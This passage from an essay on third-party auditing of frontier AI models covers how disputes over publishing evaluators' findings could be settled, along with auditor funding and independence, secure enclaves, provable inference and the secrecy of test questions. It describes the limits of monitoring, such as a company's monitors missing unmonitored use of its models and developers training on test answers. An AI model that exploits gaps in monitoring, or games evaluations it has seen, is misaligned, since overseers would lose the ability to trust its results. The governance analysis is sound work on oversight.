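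To compare the alternatives, take the invented company from the section on embedded evaluators. Its monitors caught 90 of 100 planted incidents, but a third of its AI use went unmonitored, so it would catch only about 60% of misbehaviour. Suppose a paragraph in the evaluator's draft states the unmonitored fraction and names the research projects involved, and the company wants to delete the whole paragraph.

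| | Company veto | Neutral referee | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads the paragraph | The company's own reviewers | A referee bound to secrecy, who hears both sides | Officials who can also demand the underlying records |
| Likely decision | Delete all of it | Delete the project names and keep the fraction | Order the company to monitor the rest |
| What the public learns | That 90 of 100 were caught, and perhaps that evidence is missing | That the company would catch about 60% | Possibly nothing until the regulator imposes a penalty |

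The referee gives readers the most information because she can report the fraction without the names. METR's November evidence overlapped too much with Anthropic's commercial secrets to be separated from them so easily. Still, a referee who had read it could say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusion, so readers would no longer have to rely on METR alone.

A regulator is better placed to get the gap fixed. A contract could therefore have a referee decide whether the paragraph can be published, and allow the evaluator to send the full text to the regulator.

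### Who pays and who chooses the evaluator

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that a basic audit lasting a few weeks or months would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one would cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing would cost several million dollars a year. It says payment must not depend on the audit's result, but considers this insufficient because an auditor who hopes for more work still has a reason to please the client. It calls for progress by the end of 2026 towards paying auditors in ways that do not depend on the companies they audit.

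Another safeguard limits the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client. Other industries typically set the benchmark at 10% or 15%. At 15%, an evaluator would need at least seven clients, and there are not many more frontier developers than that. The paper accepts that the limit for AI may have to be higher.

METR took no payment for its November assessment. According to Bot Mutiny, it assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for over eleven weeks, and Anthropic let it use its models for free. Even without a fee, METR still needs Anthropic's permission to return. Banks fund the OCC through fees but cannot choose their examiners, which suggests that who chooses the examiner matters more than who pays.

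Giving the choice to a neutral body would start a new argument about who is neutral. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

Compulsory audits do not solve the problem either. New York City's hiring law requires audits but lets employers choose the auditor and decide whether the law covers their tools. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, suggests that the law's scope was too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warns that a badly designed audit system could do more to protect AI companies than people. There are far fewer frontier developers than employers in New York City, so a regulator could more easily check whether each developer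 had complied.

### Limits on evaluators' later work

Companies want to stop an evaluator from carrying their secrets to a rival. RUSI's list of controls includes non-compete clauses for intellectual property, while *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

The *Pickett* order barred experts from working on patents for the DNA program until two years after the case. That was a small burden for a software engineer, who could take almost any other job. An AI evaluator has only a handful of developers to evaluate, so a similar ban on evaluating a second developer could put the evaluator out of business.

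A ban on building competing models would protect secrets with far fewer drawbacks. An organisation could also separate its teams, so that people who saw one developer's secrets did not work with another's. Because experts are scarce, *Frontier AI Auditing* would let someone who had recently left a developer work on one narrow technical part of an audit, but not lead the audit.

### What happens after a bad finding

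RUSI proposes requiring evaluators who discover a dangerous ability to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours. It also suggests legal protection for research done in good faith. The deadline would get the warning to the people who can fix the problem, but it would not oblige them to fix it.

Bank validators face the same difficulty, so regulators ask for "effective challenge" by people with enough standing to get a model changed. The Basel back-test goes further by requiring a bank to hold more capital if its model fails too often. A frontier developer could agree in advance to delay a release after a certain result, but a measure of danger is much harder to agree on than a count of trading losses. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that nobody has yet settled on detailed criteria for such audits.

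A refusal of access is easier to identify. If a company withholds evidence without a good reason, the paper recommends that the auditor draw an adverse inference, citing accounting standards as precedents. The *Houston* teachers' case had a comparable effect, since the school district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores the teachers could not verify. An AI developer's customers could likewise refuse to rely on a safety claim that no evaluator had been able to check.

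### Supervised rooms and company hardware

Better security can remove some reasons for refusing access. The simplest method is to have the evaluator work on the developer's equipment:

1. The company gives her a monitored computer or a desk in its offices.
2. She examines the model and documents through the company's systems, which record what she does.
3. She leaves with only the notes and results that the contract lets her take.

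On-site work protects the weights and documents but takes office space and staff time. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) called it the preferred format but unfeasible at the time. By October 2026, METR had a team inside Anthropic.

Evaluators' own systems can be a weak point. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nothing sensitive was obtained, but called both incidents near-misses. Working on the company's hardware reduces this risk but makes it easier for the company to watch the tests.

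### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. An evaluator can use one to test a model without seeing its weights, while the developer does not see her tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, call the arrangement a verifiable clean room. It works roughly like this:

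1. The two sides agree on a program and on the results it may release.
2. The enclave produces a signed record of the program, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends in encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in encrypted tests.
4. The program runs the tests and can also record the model's internal calculations.
5. Only the agreed results leave the enclave.

The think tank Pour Demain tried this with GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters. The enclave slowed the inspection by 33–38%, according to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company supplied the enclaves. Most of the total slowdown came from the inspection software. In one set of timings, an operation took 0.445 seconds in normal use, 1.567 seconds with the inspection software, and 2.168 seconds with that software inside the enclave, which is nearly five times as long as normal but still practical for a few thousand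 tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested a similar arrangement, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

Enclaves are less useful for open-ended work. If a surprising result makes the evaluator want to look at something else, the developer may have to approve a new program. An enclave also holds only what the developer puts into it, so the evaluator cannot use it to find an incident report that the developer never mentioned.

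### Proving which model produced an output

An evaluator also needs to know that the model she tested is the one the public uses. A developer could give her a cautious version and sell a more permissive one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* suggests giving each version an arbitrary identification number. The number reveals nothing about the model, but the evaluator still has to rely on the developer to use the right one.

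Cryptography can remove that reliance. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that uses a kind of proof called a zkSNARK. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes one set of weights without revealing them, and then attaches a proof to each answer that those weights produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the evaluator's report includes the commitment, customers can confirm that they are using the model she tested.

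*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that producing these proofs costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally. If the developer had to prove only a random 1% of its answers, the proofs would add 70% to 95% to the normal cost. A developer that secretly used another model for one answer in 20 would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of escaping detection in 100 random checks. These checks work only if the developer doesn't know which answers it will have to prove until it has given them.

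A proof shows which model answered, but not whether the answer was safe or what other models the company runs without proofs. Proofs, enclaves and locked rooms also don't determine whether the evaluator may publish her findings. A developer could let her run every test she wanted and still delete the results from her report.

### The evaluator's own secrets

Evaluators have secrets too. *Ensuring mutual privacy* defines the problem with four sets. Write *P*ₘ for what the model's owner wants to hide and *R*ₑ for what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*ₑ is what the evaluator wants to hide, and *R*ₘ is what the owner needs from her. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

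*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

Each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, while the developer wants to see the evaluator's questions to check the result.

An evaluator has good reason to keep her test questions secret. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems on a 100-question test, but its developer has trained it on the answers to 50 of them. It will get those 50 right and about 20 of the others, scoring about 70 instead of 40. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning test kept their most closely guarded questions away from OpenAI's o3 for this reason. In biology or cybersecurity, the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous.

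*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that developers promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. It also suggests planting canary data, distinctive text that could later show whether a model had been trained on the test. The auditors of pymetrics also kept their planned tests secret, but a leak would do more harm to an evaluator who wants to reuse her questions on later models.

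An evaluator who keeps a test secret is also in the position of the DNA software vendors. A developer that disputes a bad result may want to examine the test, just as Corey Pickett wanted to examine the code. If the evaluator objects that disclosure would ruin the test, a referee could inspect it in confidence, or the two sides could rerun it in an enclave.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The older procedures were slow. More than five years passed between CK's first court victory and the European ruling on her phone contract, though the ruling still helped other people because credit agencies kept using similar scores. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, so it proposes certificates that name the model version and safeguards they cover and lapse when something important changes. A referee would also have to be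 available from the first day of the contract, because a ruling made after the model is retired is of little use to the people who used it.

Disclosing findings about frontier models can also do more damage than disclosing how a credit score works, which might help an applicant get a loan she should not have. RUSI notes that attackers can learn about a model's weaknesses and defences from evaluation results, and competitors can learn what its developer has achieved. Bank examinations are a closer comparison, because a leaked criticism could start a run. But the risk of a run is a reason to keep even the overall judgment of a bank confidential, whereas an AI evaluator can often report that safeguards failed without giving the details of an attack.

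The third difference is who can complain. Loomis, CK and the Houston teachers each had a decision to challenge and could ask a court to examine it. A catastrophic risk from a frontier model affects almost everyone but gives no one an individual decision to take to court. The Commons committee, acting for the public, asked about METR's evidence and received only a letter. Bank examiners can act without a complaint or the bank's consent, but an evaluator with a private contract needs the developer's invitation.
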